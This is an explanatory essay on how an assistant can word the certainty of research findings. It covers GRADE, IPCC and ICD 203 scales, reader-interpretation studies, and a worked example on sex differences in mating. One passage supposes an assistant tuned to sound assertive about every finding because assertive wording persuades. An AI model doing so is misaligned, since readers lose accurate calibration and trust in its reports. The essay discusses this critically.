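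That rule did not end the confusion. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, explains that ICD 203 never defined its confidence levels, so each agency used its own criteria and many analysts seemed to settle on "moderate" by default. The paper gives the example of judging, with low confidence, that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, which makes no sense because an analyst with so little trust in the basis for a forecast should not be almost certain of it. The IPCC has had similar trouble. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of its later reports, mentions criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales are unclear. An assistant that labels everything "moderate evidence" would repeat the analysts' habit, and its users would learn nothing from the label.

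### Wording a dispute about causes

Suppose large surveys in many countries show that night-shift workers are slightly less happy than day workers. Some researchers think night work lowers people's mood, while others think people with fewer options, who were already less happy, end up on the night shift. The wording would differ across the three systems.

| | GRADE phrases | IPCC scales | ICD 203 |
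|---|---|---|---|
| What they put into words | Size of the effect and certainty of the evidence | Confidence, based on evidence and agreement; likelihood as a percentage | Likelihood as a percentage; confidence in its basis, in a separate sentence |
| The night-shift dispute | "Night shifts may reduce happiness slightly" | "Medium evidence, low agreement that night shifts cause the gap" | "Night shifts likely (55–80%) cause part of the gap" |
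| Main advantage | Separates size from certainty | Shows that researchers disagree | Gives a number that readers can compare |
| Main drawback | Doesn't show disagreement | Gives no size unless the writer adds one | The number may have no real basis |

GRADE's phrases are the best starting point for a dispute about causes, because the writer has to choose between a causal verb such as "reduce" and a noncausal phrase such as "is associated with". Santesso and colleagues suggest wording such as "age may be associated with hip fractures" for studies that measure only an association. An assistant can therefore write "night-shift workers are slightly less happy on average" without a qualifier, since the surveys agree, and use "may" only in the sentence about the cause.

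The IPCC's agreement scale shows whether informed people read the same evidence differently, which GRADE's phrases leave out. There is a precedent in social science for using it without confidence levels or percentages. In the IPCC's 2007 report, Working Group III, which the IPCC says draws mainly on the social sciences, used only the words for evidence and agreement.

Percentages fit this kind of dispute badly because they work best for an event that will either happen or not, such as an invasion. But night work may both lower people's mood and attract people who were already less happy, so the probabilities of the two explanations needn't add up to 100%, and no single event will show which side was right. ICD 203 also requires analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations and to identify what new information would change their judgement, and these requirements suit the problem very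 well.

### How readers take the words

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and estimated the probability that the IPCC meant. In all 25 samples, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. For example, one sentence described more frequent heat waves as "very likely", which means at least 90% on the IPCC's scale. Most readers put the probability at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

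Some readers could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while others saw each term's range in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Readers who saw the range in the sentence gave estimates that matched the IPCC's meaning more often, distinguished the terms better, and agreed more closely across languages. The improvement was greatest for the most extreme terms, where the share of correct readings doubled.

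Readers' estimates are pulled towards 50% partly because the IPCC's definitions don't match ordinary usage. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that includes 24 studies of how people put numbers on such words, "very likely" averaged 84%, which is within ICD 203's range but below the IPCC's. Budescu therefore recommends redefining the terms to fit ordinary usage. Definitions based on American readers' usage matched British and Australian readers' estimates about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Careless answers may also contribute to the pull. If the right answer is 95%, a careless reader can overshoot by only five points but undershoot by far more, which lowers the average.

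Numbers also help readers interpret ICD 203's terms as intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest and highest probability that the writers could have meant. They measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If a reader answered 1–15% for "very unlikely", which officially means 5–20%, the overlap would be 53%, because the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together.

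| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap | Best guess within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| In a table, one click away | 39% | 64% |
| By hovering over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link to the table opened it. So if an assistant defines its terms on a help page, or once at the start of a long conversation, most users will probably miss the definitions.

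The topic of a sentence also affects how people interpret the words in it. Readers took "likely" to mean 73% on average in the intelligence sentences, but Wintle and colleagues cite a study by Budescu's group in which the average was only 54% in sentences about climate. *Lost in translation* reports that Chinese readers' interpretations differed more from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' did, so an assistant can't assume that a phrase that works in English will convey the same strength in another language.

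Two phrases can also express the same probability but push readers in opposite directions. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although other people had assigned the two phrases the same probability. This can easily bias a summary. An assistant could write "there is some evidence that" before findings it favors and "it is far from certain that" before findings it doesn't, and each sentence would be defensible on its own. Using the same construction for both kinds of finding prevents this.

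### Choosing a number

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* concludes that researchers consistently criticise using probability words alone. But adding a percentage to a grade is risky when nobody has calculated one. "Moderate-certainty evidence (70%)" looks precise, but the reader can't tell what has a 70% chance of happening. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against interpreting the IPCC's confidence levels as probabilities, and the same warning makes sense for GRADE's levels.

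A percentage is useful when the assistant can say what outcome it refers to. For the experiment on background music, a method described earlier gave roughly a 40% chance that another experiment of the same size would find a significant effect in the same direction. A user can understand that figure, and researchers could test it. When no such figure is available, the assistant can still give the size of the effect and the number of studies or participants, because most readers learn more from "one experiment on 40 students" than from "low certainty".

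People sometimes object that numbers give a false impression of rigour. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit raised this objection when their director, Alan Barnes, asked them to write estimates such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that the analysts got used to the numbers over the eight-year trial and paid more attention to their judgements. A range, or a rounded figure with "about", avoids suggesting more precision than the assistant has.

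### What stated uncertainty does to readers

Scientists and journalists often worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and found that the effect of admitting uncertainty depends on the kind of uncertainty people read about.

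| What readers learned | Typical effect on belief, credibility or intentions |
|---|---|
| Experts or studies disagree | Negative or none |
| The estimate has a range or a probability | Positive or none |
| Something is still unknown, or the study has limitations | Mixed |
| Science may always change | Mixed, from few experiments |

"Negative" here includes any fall in readers' belief in the claim, even when they should believe it less because they have learned that the evidence is weak. The harmful cases are those in which readers lose confidence in a well-supported claim, or lose trust in a source because it was honest. Many of the experiments were also small, and studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished.

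The results on disagreement are still a good reason to use "researchers disagree" carefully. If an assistant writes that researchers disagree about night shifts in general, readers may doubt the gap in happiness as well as its cause. Reports of disagreement also make it easier for readers to keep believing what they already believed. In one of the experiments that Gustafson and Rice describe, reading that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines view them more favourably and opponents view them less favourably.

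Vague statements of uncertainty damage readers' trust more than precise ones. In the largest set of experiments in the review, with 5,633 participants, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that expressing uncertainty in words slightly reduced trust in the source, but expressing it in numbers did not. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) quotes an example from this research in which readers learned that there was "some uncertainty" around an unemployment figure, which could be "somewhat higher or lower". That wording could describe almost any statistic, so readers can't use it to judge how far off the figure might be, and they may reasonably suspect that the writer doesn't know either.

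Readers may treat evidence as strong if they aren't told how strong it is. In 2021 Schneider and colleagues ran two online experiments in which about 2,100 Americans saw a graphic on how well eye protection reduces the spread of Covid-19. People trusted the information less, and thought eye protection less effective, when the graphic described the evidence as low quality. When it gave no rating, they responded much as they did when it described the evidence as high quality. If this holds for other subjects, an assistant that reports a weak finding without saying the evidence is weak is overclaiming, even if the report is accurate.

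People also share posts less when the wording is uncertain. Stavrova and colleagues used a language model to score the uncertainty of about 2.2 million posts on Twitter (now X) about research findings. Posts that were one standard deviation more uncertain than the same person's average got about 4% fewer shares, and people whose posts were one standard deviation more uncertain on average got about 10% fewer. These are correlations, so the team also ran an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote a certain and an uncertain version of ten posts, and each of 292 people saw one version of each. Participants were a little less willing to share the uncertain versions (d = 0.22) and trusted them less (d = 0.39).

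But the experiment compared two kinds of bad writing. In one pair, a study either "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic helps people absorb protein or "suggests" that it "might potentially" do so. The first overclaims, since single studies rarely demonstrate anything unequivocally, and the second has three hedges where one would do. A plain version such as "people absorbed more protein in one small study" might have done better than either. Sharing also matters less for an assistant's replies than for a journalist's articles, because most replies have one reader, so the loss of trust is the more relevant result.

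The wording and length of a model's explanations affect how confident people are in its answers. Steyvers and colleagues gave 301 Americans 40 questions each, along with a model's answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People consistently overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its normal explanations (UC Irvine, 2025). When the researchers added phrases that matched the model's internal confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

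The models in that experiment are now old, but it measured readers' habits. It tested confidence in an answer to an exam question, which is closer to a model's confidence in its recall than to the strength of a body of research. Even so, the result on length suggests that explaining the evidence more fully could mislead users. Three paragraphs of background on a weak finding may convince a user more than one sentence would, whatever the paragraphs contain.

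### The case for assertive wording

An assistant that wants to correct a false belief has a reason to sound sure. *Communicating scientific findings with the public* (Hunsberger, Geraci and Vaid, 2026) reports two experiments on health misconceptions. Explanations with tentative phrases such as "evidence suggests" corrected people's beliefs, but explanations with assertive phrases such as "this is proven" corrected them best. Readers also found the assertive versions more convincing.

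When the evidence is overwhelming, an assistant can state a finding as plain fact, without a qualifier. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow IPCC authors to do this. An assistant that writes "evidence suggests that the Earth is round" is hedging reflexively, and its users may conclude that the matter is open. An assistant can state a finding plainly without using the word "proven", which is too strong for almost any finding in social science.

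Problems arise if the assistant words every finding assertively because assertive wording persuades. Suppose it reports 100 findings. Half have strong support, and 90% of those are true. The other half have weak support, and 40% of those are true. The Brier score measures how closely a reader's beliefs would match the truth, with lower scores being better.

| What the assistant does | What the reader believes | Brier score |
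|---|---|---|
| Words each finding to fit its support | 90% for the strong findings, 40% for the weak | 0.17 |
| Sounds certain about everything, and the reader trusts it | 95% for every finding | 0.32 |
| Sounds certain about everything, and the reader has learned to discount it | 65% for every finding | 0.23 |
| Hedges everything equally | 50% for every finding | 0.25 |

A reader who trusts an assistant that states every finding assertively ends up worse off than one who gives every finding even odds of being true. A reader who has learned to discount the assistant's confidence does better, but also doubts the strong findings, so assertive wording no longer persuades them even when the evidence warrants it. Hedging every finding causes a similar loss.

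Each assertive sentence can still look like an improvement when someone judges it alone. A test like the one by Hunsberger and colleagues measures how well one explanation changes one belief, not what happens to a reader who has seen a thousand confident answers, some of them wrong. A company that tuned an assistant's wording on such tests could therefore make it more persuasive but less informative.

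The assistant can remove part of the conflict by describing weak evidence plainly instead of hedging the claim, as in the earlier reply about background music. ODNI similarly asks its analysts to express judgements as clearly as they can and not to avoid difficult ones to reduce the risk of being wrong.

When an assistant writes "probably" because the evidence is moderate, it will convince fewer people than if it had left the word out, and some of the people it fails to convince would have been better off believing the claim. It should still use the word, because users can't rely on its confident statements unless it reserves them for claims with strong support.

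### A sentence pattern

An assistant can fit what a user most needs into two or three sentences:

> [Claim, including who it applies to and the size of the effect]. The evidence for this is [grade in plain words], mainly because [reason]. [Specific new evidence] would make it stronger or weaker.

For minimum wages, the grading sheet supplies every part:

> Researchers typically estimate that when a minimum-wage rise lifts low-paid workers' average pay by 10%, their employment falls by about 1.3%. The evidence that job losses are this small is fairly weak, mainly because places that raise their minimum wage may differ from other places in ways that also affect jobs. It would be stronger if rival research teams agreed on how to count the jobs.

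Santesso and colleagues offer two ways of reporting a result, either giving the estimate and then its grade, or combining them in one phrase such as "may reduce slightly". An assistant that does both risks making readers discount the finding twice, so the opening sentence has no "may". The combined phrase is better when there is room for only one sentence, as in "Raising the minimum wage may eliminate few jobs relative to the pay that workers gain."

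The model should give a reason for the grade because the word alone is easy to misread. One reason is usually enough, and it should be the problem that lowered the grade most. Listing six limitations makes the reply longer without showing which one matters. The reason also has to be specific to this evidence, so "human behaviour is complex" is too general.

The sentence about new evidence shows readers that the grade could change and what evidence to look for. "More research is needed" doesn't do this. For the background music experiment, the assistant can add, "A repeat with about 800 people would show whether the effect is real and how large it is."

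When researchers agree on a pattern but dispute its cause, the assistant should apply the pattern twice, because the two claims have different grades:

> Large surveys in many countries consistently show that night-shift workers are slightly less happy on average than day workers. It is much less clear whether night work causes the gap, mainly because less happy people may be more likely to take these jobs. Studies that follow the same people before and after they change shifts would help.

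Some claims don't need all the parts. If the evidence is overwhelming, the claim and its size are enough, and "men are taller than women on average" doesn't need a note on its certainty. If a user wants a single line, the assistant can drop the sentence about new evidence, then shorten the reason. It should keep the size and a word for the grade, because readers who see neither are likely to assume that the effect is large and the evidence is good.

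## Worked example: sex differences in mating behaviour

Someone who asks an assistant whether men and women differ in dating and sex is asking about several claims. Men and women may differ in what they say they want in a partner, in how much they want sex, and in whom they are attracted to when they meet. Two related claims are that women's preferences change over the menstrual cycle and that evolution explains all of this. The evidence for these five claims ranges from strong to very weak, so the assistant should grade each one separately.

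### What men and women say they want

In 1989 the psychologist David Buss published *Sex differences in human mate preferences*, which supplied the data for much of the later debate. Buss and local collaborators asked more than 10,000 people, in 37 samples from 33 countries, how important various traits were in a partner. Women rated good financial prospects higher than men did in 36 of the samples, and men rated good looks higher in 34. In all 37, men preferred a younger spouse and women an older one.

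*Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries* (Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues, 2020) put similar questions to 14,399 people in 2016. Participants described their ideal long-term partner on seven-point scales, such as one from "very poor financial prospects" to "very good financial prospects". On average, women's ideal partner had better financial prospects than men's (5.48 against 5.11, d = 0.30), and men's ideal partner was better looking than women's (5.85 against 5.56, d = 0.27). Both sexes set a higher standard for kindness, intelligence and health than for looks or financial prospects.

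The gap on money ran in the same direction in every country, from 0.12 in Spain to 0.56 in China. The gap on looks ranged from 0.50 in Brazil to just below zero in China, where women's ratings were higher than men's. An assistant that writes "in every culture, men care more about looks" therefore overclaims, even though the average difference is well established.

A third large survey, *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024), covered 10,358 people in 43 countries. It found a sex difference of 0.22 for looks, close to the earlier figure, but 0.71 for earning potential. Eastwick and colleagues averaged people's ratings of "ambitious", "financially secure" and "good job", while Walter and colleagues asked one question about financial prospects. The size of the gap on money evidently depends a good deal on the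 question and the sample.

Critics can fairly object that many participants were students or other volunteers, and that people may give the answers their culture expects. Buss's questions were also ambiguous, as Walter and colleagues point out. Someone who rated "good financial prospects" as unimportant might not care about money, or might want a partner of modest means. Walter and colleagues removed that ambiguity by asking what level of each trait people wanted, and the differences remained. This claim is only about what people say they want, so the worry about cultural expectations matters less here than it would for a claim about what they do.

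Most of the cross-cultural studies that Walter and colleagues reviewed had reanalysed Buss's data, so they add little independent evidence.

Summaries can also easily misstate what a study measured. The questionnaire in the 45-country study had no room for a question on preferred age, so Walter and colleagues compared the ages of people's actual partners. Yet the abstract says men "prefer attractive, young mates", and *Gender Differences in Human Mate Preferences*, a teaching chapter by Brohmer, Gül and Korda, describes the result as a "preferred age difference". The evidence on stated age preferences comes from older work such as Buss's, and a model that has read only abstracts and summaries would probably miss this.

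The claim is descriptive, so it starts at high. The volunteer samples might justify a deduction, but three teams that recruited and questioned people separately found the same average differences in looks and money. That these differences exist can therefore stay at high. Their size drops to moderate for inconsistency, because one estimate for money is more than twice the other. The assistant can write:

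> In surveys across dozens of countries, women say they want a well-off partner somewhat more than men do, and men say they want a good-looking partner somewhat more than women do.

### Casual sex and sex drive

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Russell Clark and Elaine Hatfield had student assistants approach strangers of the opposite sex on a university campus. Each assistant asked for a date, invited the stranger to their apartment, or proposed going to bed. Men and women were about equally likely to accept the date. But 69% of men and 6% of women agreed to visit the apartment, and 75% of men and no women agreed to sex.

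This famous result comes from only 97 people, or about 16 for each combination of sex and request. When none of 16 women accepts, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. Brohmer and colleagues describe a replication with 240 people in Austria, published in 2025 by Kunz and Greitemeyer. In it, 28% of men and 5% of women agreed to sex, and 38% of men and 10% of women agreed to visit the apartment. Men were also more likely to accept a date (40% against 15%), a gap that the original study did not find. The difference in willingness to have sex was in the same direction as before, but an assistant that quotes 75% and 0% as typical would exaggerate it.

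Terri Conley concluded in 2011 that women in the original study may have been turning down an unappealing stranger rather than casual sex in general. In her research, men and women alike expected a woman who made such a proposal to be better in bed than a man who did. The large gap between the sexes disappeared when participants imagined offers from celebrities or close friends.

Measures that involve no stranger avoid this problem. *Sex Drive* (Frankenbach, Weber and colleagues, 2022) combined 211 studies with 621,463 participants. It defined sex drive as a person's average sexual motivation over time, and measured it by how often people thought about sex, felt desire and masturbated. Men scored higher on all of these, by 0.69 standard deviations overall (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.81). This figure is Hedges' g, which is nearly identical to Cohen's d in samples of this size. The difference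 was 0.76 for sexual thoughts, 0.75 for masturbation and 0.58 for how often people felt desire. It was 0.40 for how intense the desire was.

People may not answer such questions honestly, so Frankenbach and colleagues estimated how much this matters. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, both sexes should have about the same average number of opposite-sex partners, because each new pairing adds one partner to the man's count and one to the woman's. When men report more partners or more frequent intercourse than women, at least some of the reports are probably wrong. The gap on measures like these was 0.15. Subtracting it from 0.69 leaves 0.54, which Frankenbach and colleagues regard as a lower limit, because people may be more tempted to misreport their partners than their thoughts.

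Statistical tests found no sign of publication bias, and studies that focused on sex differences in sex drive did not find significantly larger differences than other studies did. In 2024 Conley and Yang replied with *Can Sociocultural and Contextual Factors Explain Gender Differences in Sex Drive?*, arguing that women have worse sex than men and that this could account for the gap. They accept that most studies find a higher sex drive in men but dispute the cause. Their explanation applies less obviously to sexual thoughts and masturbation, which don't require a partner, although disappointing experiences could reduce a person's interest in sex generally.

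The claim that men report a stronger sex drive and more interest in casual sex than women has high certainty, because campus experiments, surveys and private behaviour all support it. The size of the underlying difference in sex drive has moderate certainty, because nobody knows exactly how much of the reported difference comes from how men and women report their sex drive.

### Putting d into plain terms

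Few users will know what 0.69 standard deviations means. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, three formulas translate d into something easier to picture:

overlap between the two curves = 2 × Φ(−d ÷ 2)

chance that a random man scores above a random woman = Φ(d ÷ √2)

share of men who score above the average woman = Φ(d)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and a spreadsheet calculates it with NORM.S.DIST(x, TRUE). For d = 0.69, the overlap is 2 × Φ(−0.345) = 2 × 0.365, or 73%. The second formula divides by √2 because the gap between two randomly chosen people varies more than either person's score. It gives Φ(0.488), or 69%, where 50% would mean no difference. By the third formula, about three-quarters of men have a stronger sex drive than the average woman, and by symmetry about a quarter of women have a stronger one than the average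 man.

| Difference | d | Overlap | Chance that a random member of the higher-scoring sex scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference for looks (Eastwick and colleagues) | 0.22 | 91% | 56% |
| Stated preference for good financial prospects (Walter and colleagues) | 0.30 | 88% | 58% |
| Sex drive (Frankenbach and colleagues) | 0.69 | 73% | 69% |
| Stated preference for earning potential (Eastwick and colleagues) | 0.71 | 72% | 69% |

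The same result sounds like a small difference when stated as "the sexes overlap by 73%" and a large one when stated as "three-quarters of men exceed the average woman". The chance that a random man outscores a random woman is probably the easiest measure to understand, and the assistant should use it for every finding it compares.

Differences also look bigger at the extremes. With d = 0.69, about 2% of women and nearly 10% of men have a sex drive more than two standard deviations above the average woman's, a ratio of about four to one. Someone who has mostly noticed extreme cases may therefore sincerely believe that men and women hardly overlap. The exact ratio may differ, because real scores may not follow a bell curve closely at the extremes.

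Combining several traits makes the sexes easier to tell apart. PsyPost's *Cross-cultural study finds wide gap in what men and women want* (2015) reported that researchers could predict a person's sex with 92% accuracy from their partner preferences, using Buss's data on 18 traits. Walter and colleagues reached 63% accuracy with five traits, in a sample where guessing "woman" every time would have scored 55%. They also calculated the *Mahalanobis distance*, D, which works like d for several traits at once and accounts for correlations between them. It averaged 0.73 for their five traits and 1.46 for Buss's 18. With equal numbers of men and women, the best possible accuracy is about Φ(D ÷ 2), which gives 64% and 77%. The reported 92% is well above 77%, perhaps because that prediction also used preferred age, which the 1.46 leaves out. An assistant that quotes any of these percentages should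 also say how many preferences were used.

### Whether people like what they say they want

In 2008 Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel published a study of 163 students who went speed-dating. Beforehand, the men said they cared more about looks and the women said they cared more about earning prospects. But looks predicted whom the men liked about as well as whom the women liked, and the same was true of earning prospects. The students' stated preferences also did little to predict which dates they liked.

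In 2014, Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues published a meta-analysis in which a partner's looks correlated at about 0.4 with romantic interest or satisfaction for both sexes, and earning prospects at about 0.1. The same year, Andrea Meltzer and colleagues reported on four studies of newlyweds, in which husbands were more satisfied over the first four years if outside observers had rated their wives as attractive, while wives' satisfaction didn't depend on their husbands' looks. Eastwick's group replied that the four studies belonged in the meta-analysis, where they would barely change the average. Meltzer's group answered that sex differences should appear mainly in long-term relationships, and that an average dominated by other kinds of study could hide them. The answer depends on which studies count as tests of the same claim, which is the reference class problem again.

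Another objection, made by Norman Li and colleagues in 2013, is that student speed-dating events include few very unattractive or very poor people. If men mostly want to avoid unattractive partners and women mostly want to avoid poor ones, sex differences would appear only when such people take part. Li and colleagues found these differences when they included people at the low end of attractiveness or wealth.

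Eastwick and colleagues designed their 43-country study to settle a related question, whether people are happier with partners who match their personal ideals. It was a *registered report*, meaning a journal accepted the plan before the team had the results. Participants rated 35 traits in an ideal partner, then rated a real person (their partner, if they had one) on the same traits and said how they felt about that person.

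The simplest test, whether people have stronger romantic feelings for partners who match their stated preferences, can mislead. Suppose Ana wants a partner who is loyal, kind and religious. Nearly everyone wants a loyal, kind partner and is happier with one, so a good match on those traits reveals little about whether Ana's own tastes matter. Eastwick and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average rating for each trait, so that only Ana's unusual interest in religion would count. The association between matching and romantic feelings fell from 0.37 to 0.19, and then to 0.11 when they also accounted for how closely the partner fitted most people's ideals.

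For single traits the effect was smaller still. On average, a partner who scored one standard deviation higher on a trait got a romantic rating 0.27 standard deviations higher. For participants whose stated preference for that trait was one standard deviation above average, the increase was about 0.31. A study needs nearly 4,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, which helps explain why earlier studies with a few hundred participants disagreed.

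The differences between men and women almost disappeared. Looks predicted romantic feelings about equally well for heterosexual men (0.46) and women (0.45), and so did earning potential (0.27 and 0.28). "Sexy" ranked 23rd of 35 traits in women's stated ideals but was the 5th strongest predictor of their feelings. For men, it ranked 17th in their ideals and 6th as a predictor. Both sexes seem to underestimate how much looks matter to them, women more than men.

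An important weakness of these results is that the same person rated the partner's looks and reported how they felt. People who are in love may see their partner as better looking, which would inflate the correlations for both sexes and could hide a difference between them. It is also unclear whether people choose partners to fit their ideals or adjust their ideals to fit their partners. A smaller sample provides some evidence on this, because its participants reported their ideals about three and a half months before the follow-up. Matching still predicted how participants felt (0.24) among those who had found a partner in the meantime, but had no effect among those who stayed single.

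Age preferences provide another test. In January 2025, Eastwick, Finkel and two colleagues published a study of 4,500 blind dates between people looking for a long-term partner. According to UC Davis, both men and women were slightly more attracted to younger dates, and the trend was equally strong in each sex, although women generally say they prefer older men. PsyPost's *Women also prefer younger romantic partners* reports that the pattern appeared in attraction, overall impression and willingness to meet again, and that it held even when the date was older than the person's stated maximum age.

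Yet men do end up with younger partners. In the 45-country study, men's partners were on average 2.3 years younger than they were, and women's were 2.4 years older. Both figures describe the same pattern, because a couple with an older man also has a younger woman. We can't tell from the gap whether men's preferences, women's preferences or social pressure produced it. Nation's *Both men and women prefer younger mates, new study finds* quotes the blind-date researchers' warning that they "did not capture actual relationship formation". Women may be drawn to a younger man on a first date and still settle down with an older one.

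In *Mate Preferences and Their Behavioral Manifestations*, Buss and Schmitt (2018) take the opposing view that evolved preferences powerfully influence mating. The two sides are partly talking about different outcomes. "Choosing" can mean liking someone on a date, being happy with a partner or marrying a particular person, and most of this evidence concerns the first two.

As a claim about prediction, this one can start at high. That stated preferences weakly predict how people feel about someone they know drops to moderate, because participants rated both the partner and their own feelings. That looks and earning prospects matter about equally to men and women is also moderate, given the conflicting results from marriages. The claim that stated preferences predict whom people end up with loses a further level for indirectness and is low. A short version could read:

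> What people say they want in a partner only weakly predicts how they feel about someone they have met. Once people have met, looks and earning prospects each seem to matter about as much to men as to women.

### Preferences across the menstrual cycle

Some evolutionary psychologists have proposed that women are more attracted to masculine or dominant men on the few days of each cycle when they can conceive. They reason that such traits once signalled good genes, which would matter most when pregnancy was possible. Early experiments, including some in which women smelled T-shirts that men had worn, seemed to support this.

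Two meta-analyses in 2014 reached opposite conclusions. Kelly Gildersleeve and colleagues combined 50 studies and found that women's preferences shifted in the predicted direction. Wendy Wood and colleagues combined 58 reports and found little support for such a shift. In their analysis, the few apparent shifts had shrunk over the years, appeared only in published studies, and depended on a broad definition of the fertile days.

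Many researchers estimated fertility by counting days from a woman's last period, but they chose different days as the fertile ones, which leaves room for selective reporting. With five independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Tests that use overlapping definitions of the fertile days aren't independent, so the chance would be lower, but still more than 5%.

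Defenders of the hypothesis can reasonably reply that counting days often misclassifies women as fertile or not, and that random errors of this kind would make a real shift look smaller. Failing to find a shift with such a crude method is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Later studies measured fertility better. In 2018 Benedict Jones and colleagues reported on 584 women who gave saliva samples and judged men's faces on several occasions. The women's preference for masculine faces didn't change with their hormone levels. The same year, Julia Jünger and colleagues reported on 157 women whose fertile days were checked with ovulation tests. On those days the women found men's bodies slightly more attractive in general, but the increase was no larger for masculine bodies. Errors from counting cycle days can't easily explain these results, although some preference that nobody has tested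 well could still shift across the cycle.

Even some researchers who favour evolutionary explanations have lost confidence in this one. In the interview *We Can't Just Lie About Sex Differences*, the evolutionary psychologist Stewart-Williams says he is "very skeptical" of the hypothesis, but adds that researchers still argue on both sides. His opinion makes it less likely that the doubts come only from hostility to evolutionary psychology, though it adds no new data.

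Because these studies can compare each woman with herself, the claim of a shift can start at high. It loses a level for unreliable measures of fertility, another for results that conflict, and at least one for likely publication bias, and ends at very low. As with nudging, the same studies support a different claim better. There is moderate-certainty evidence that any shift towards masculine faces is small or absent. "Experts are divided" would be true of the 2014 meta-analyses but would leave out what happened next. A better sentence is:

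> The evidence that women prefer more masculine men on fertile days is very weak, mainly because larger and more careful studies have not found this preference.

### Evolved tastes or social roles

The evolutionary explanation starts from the fact that pregnancy takes a woman nine months, while a man's minimum contribution to having a child is far smaller. Women who preferred partners with resources would therefore have raised more surviving children, as would men who preferred partners with signs of fertility, such as youth. In 1999, Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood proposed an alternative, now called biosocial role theory. On their account, men's greater strength and women's childbearing led societies to divide work between the sexes, and men's work brought more status. People then learned to want what suited their role, so women with little access to money looked for it in a partner.

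Both theories start from physical differences, so this is not simply a dispute over biology versus culture. They also make the same basic prediction about what men and women will say they want. Finding the predicted differences in 37 or 45 countries can't decide between the theories, because men have held more power and money in nearly all of those countries. Researchers have therefore looked at whether the differences shrink where men and women are more equal.

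Eagly and Wood reanalysed Buss's 1989 data and found that sex differences in mate preferences were smaller in more gender-equal countries, at least for preferred age. For earning capacity, the gap shrank when people had ranked the traits but not when they had rated them. Gangestad, Haselton and Buss later analysed the 1989 data again, controlling for income, latitude and region, and found no effect of equality. In 2012, Zentner and Mitura found further support for an effect, partly from a new online survey in ten countries. Almost all of this work used the same survey answers but analysed them differently.

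Walter and colleagues tried to resolve this by fixing their analysis plan in advance and using new data. They tested five preferences against six measures of gender equality, and only one of the 30 tests was significant. In that test, the gap on financial prospects was smaller in countries that scored better on the World Economic Forum's index. With 30 tests and a threshold of 0.05, chance would produce one or two significant results on average, so this is very weak support for role theory. The age gap between partners, however, was smaller in more equal countries on all six measures.

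Gangestad and Buss had used evolutionary theory to predict that people would put more weight on looks where disease was common, because looks might signal health. Walter and colleagues did not find this pattern either. People in countries with more disease wanted wealthier partners, but that association disappeared after the team controlled for national income and other differences.

Supporters of role theory can answer that a national index is a poor measure of an individual's circumstances. A woman in an equal country may still earn much less than the men she meets, and Walter and colleagues suggest that measures closer to people's experience might give different results. Even the most equal countries are not fully equal, so nobody has observed the conditions under which the theory predicts no difference.

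Supporters of the evolutionary account sometimes point to Scandinavia. UT Austin's *Genders Differ Dramatically in Evolved Mate Preferences* quotes Buss saying that the sexes differ strikingly even in Sweden and Norway. But in the 45-country data, Sweden had the smallest combined difference in preferences for looks and money, at D = 0.26, while Georgia had the largest, at 1.08. That could be read as support for role theory, but Nigeria, which is far from equal, had the smallest difference across all five traits. Either side can find a country that suits its argument, and some of the national samples were small.

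Stewart-Williams makes a broader argument against purely social explanations. For many psychological traits, sex differences are larger in richer and more equal countries, the reverse of what a simple version of role theory predicts. He accepts that not every trait follows this pattern. The partner preferences measured by Walter and colleagues mostly don't, since they hardly changed with equality. Frankenbach and colleagues also found no significant link between a country's gender inequality and the gap in sex drive.

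Research on other groups offers some evidence, but it fits both explanations. Brohmer and colleagues describe a German survey of gay, lesbian and bisexual people, in which sexual orientation made little difference to how much people valued looks and money, and some differences between men and women remained. That could mean the preferences are evolved and don't depend on whom someone is attracted to, or that boys and girls learn different tastes regardless of orientation. *The Role of Vision in the Emergence of Mate Preferences*, a study of about 90 people, found that sighted men valued looks more than sighted women did, but found no significant difference between blind men and blind women. Sighted men may learn this preference from what they see around them, or an evolved preference may need sight to develop. With only about 35 blind participants, the study could also have missed a moderate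 difference.

The weak link between stated preferences and attraction is a problem for the evolutionary account. Eastwick and colleagues note that it is hard to see how a preference could have helped our ancestors unless it affected how they felt about actual partners. The effects they found were small but not zero, and small effects can matter over many generations. Role theorists can more easily explain why people would state preferences that barely affect whom they like, since people can learn what men and women are supposed to want. But that explanation fits almost any mismatch between words and feelings, so the weak link isn't strong evidence for role theory either.

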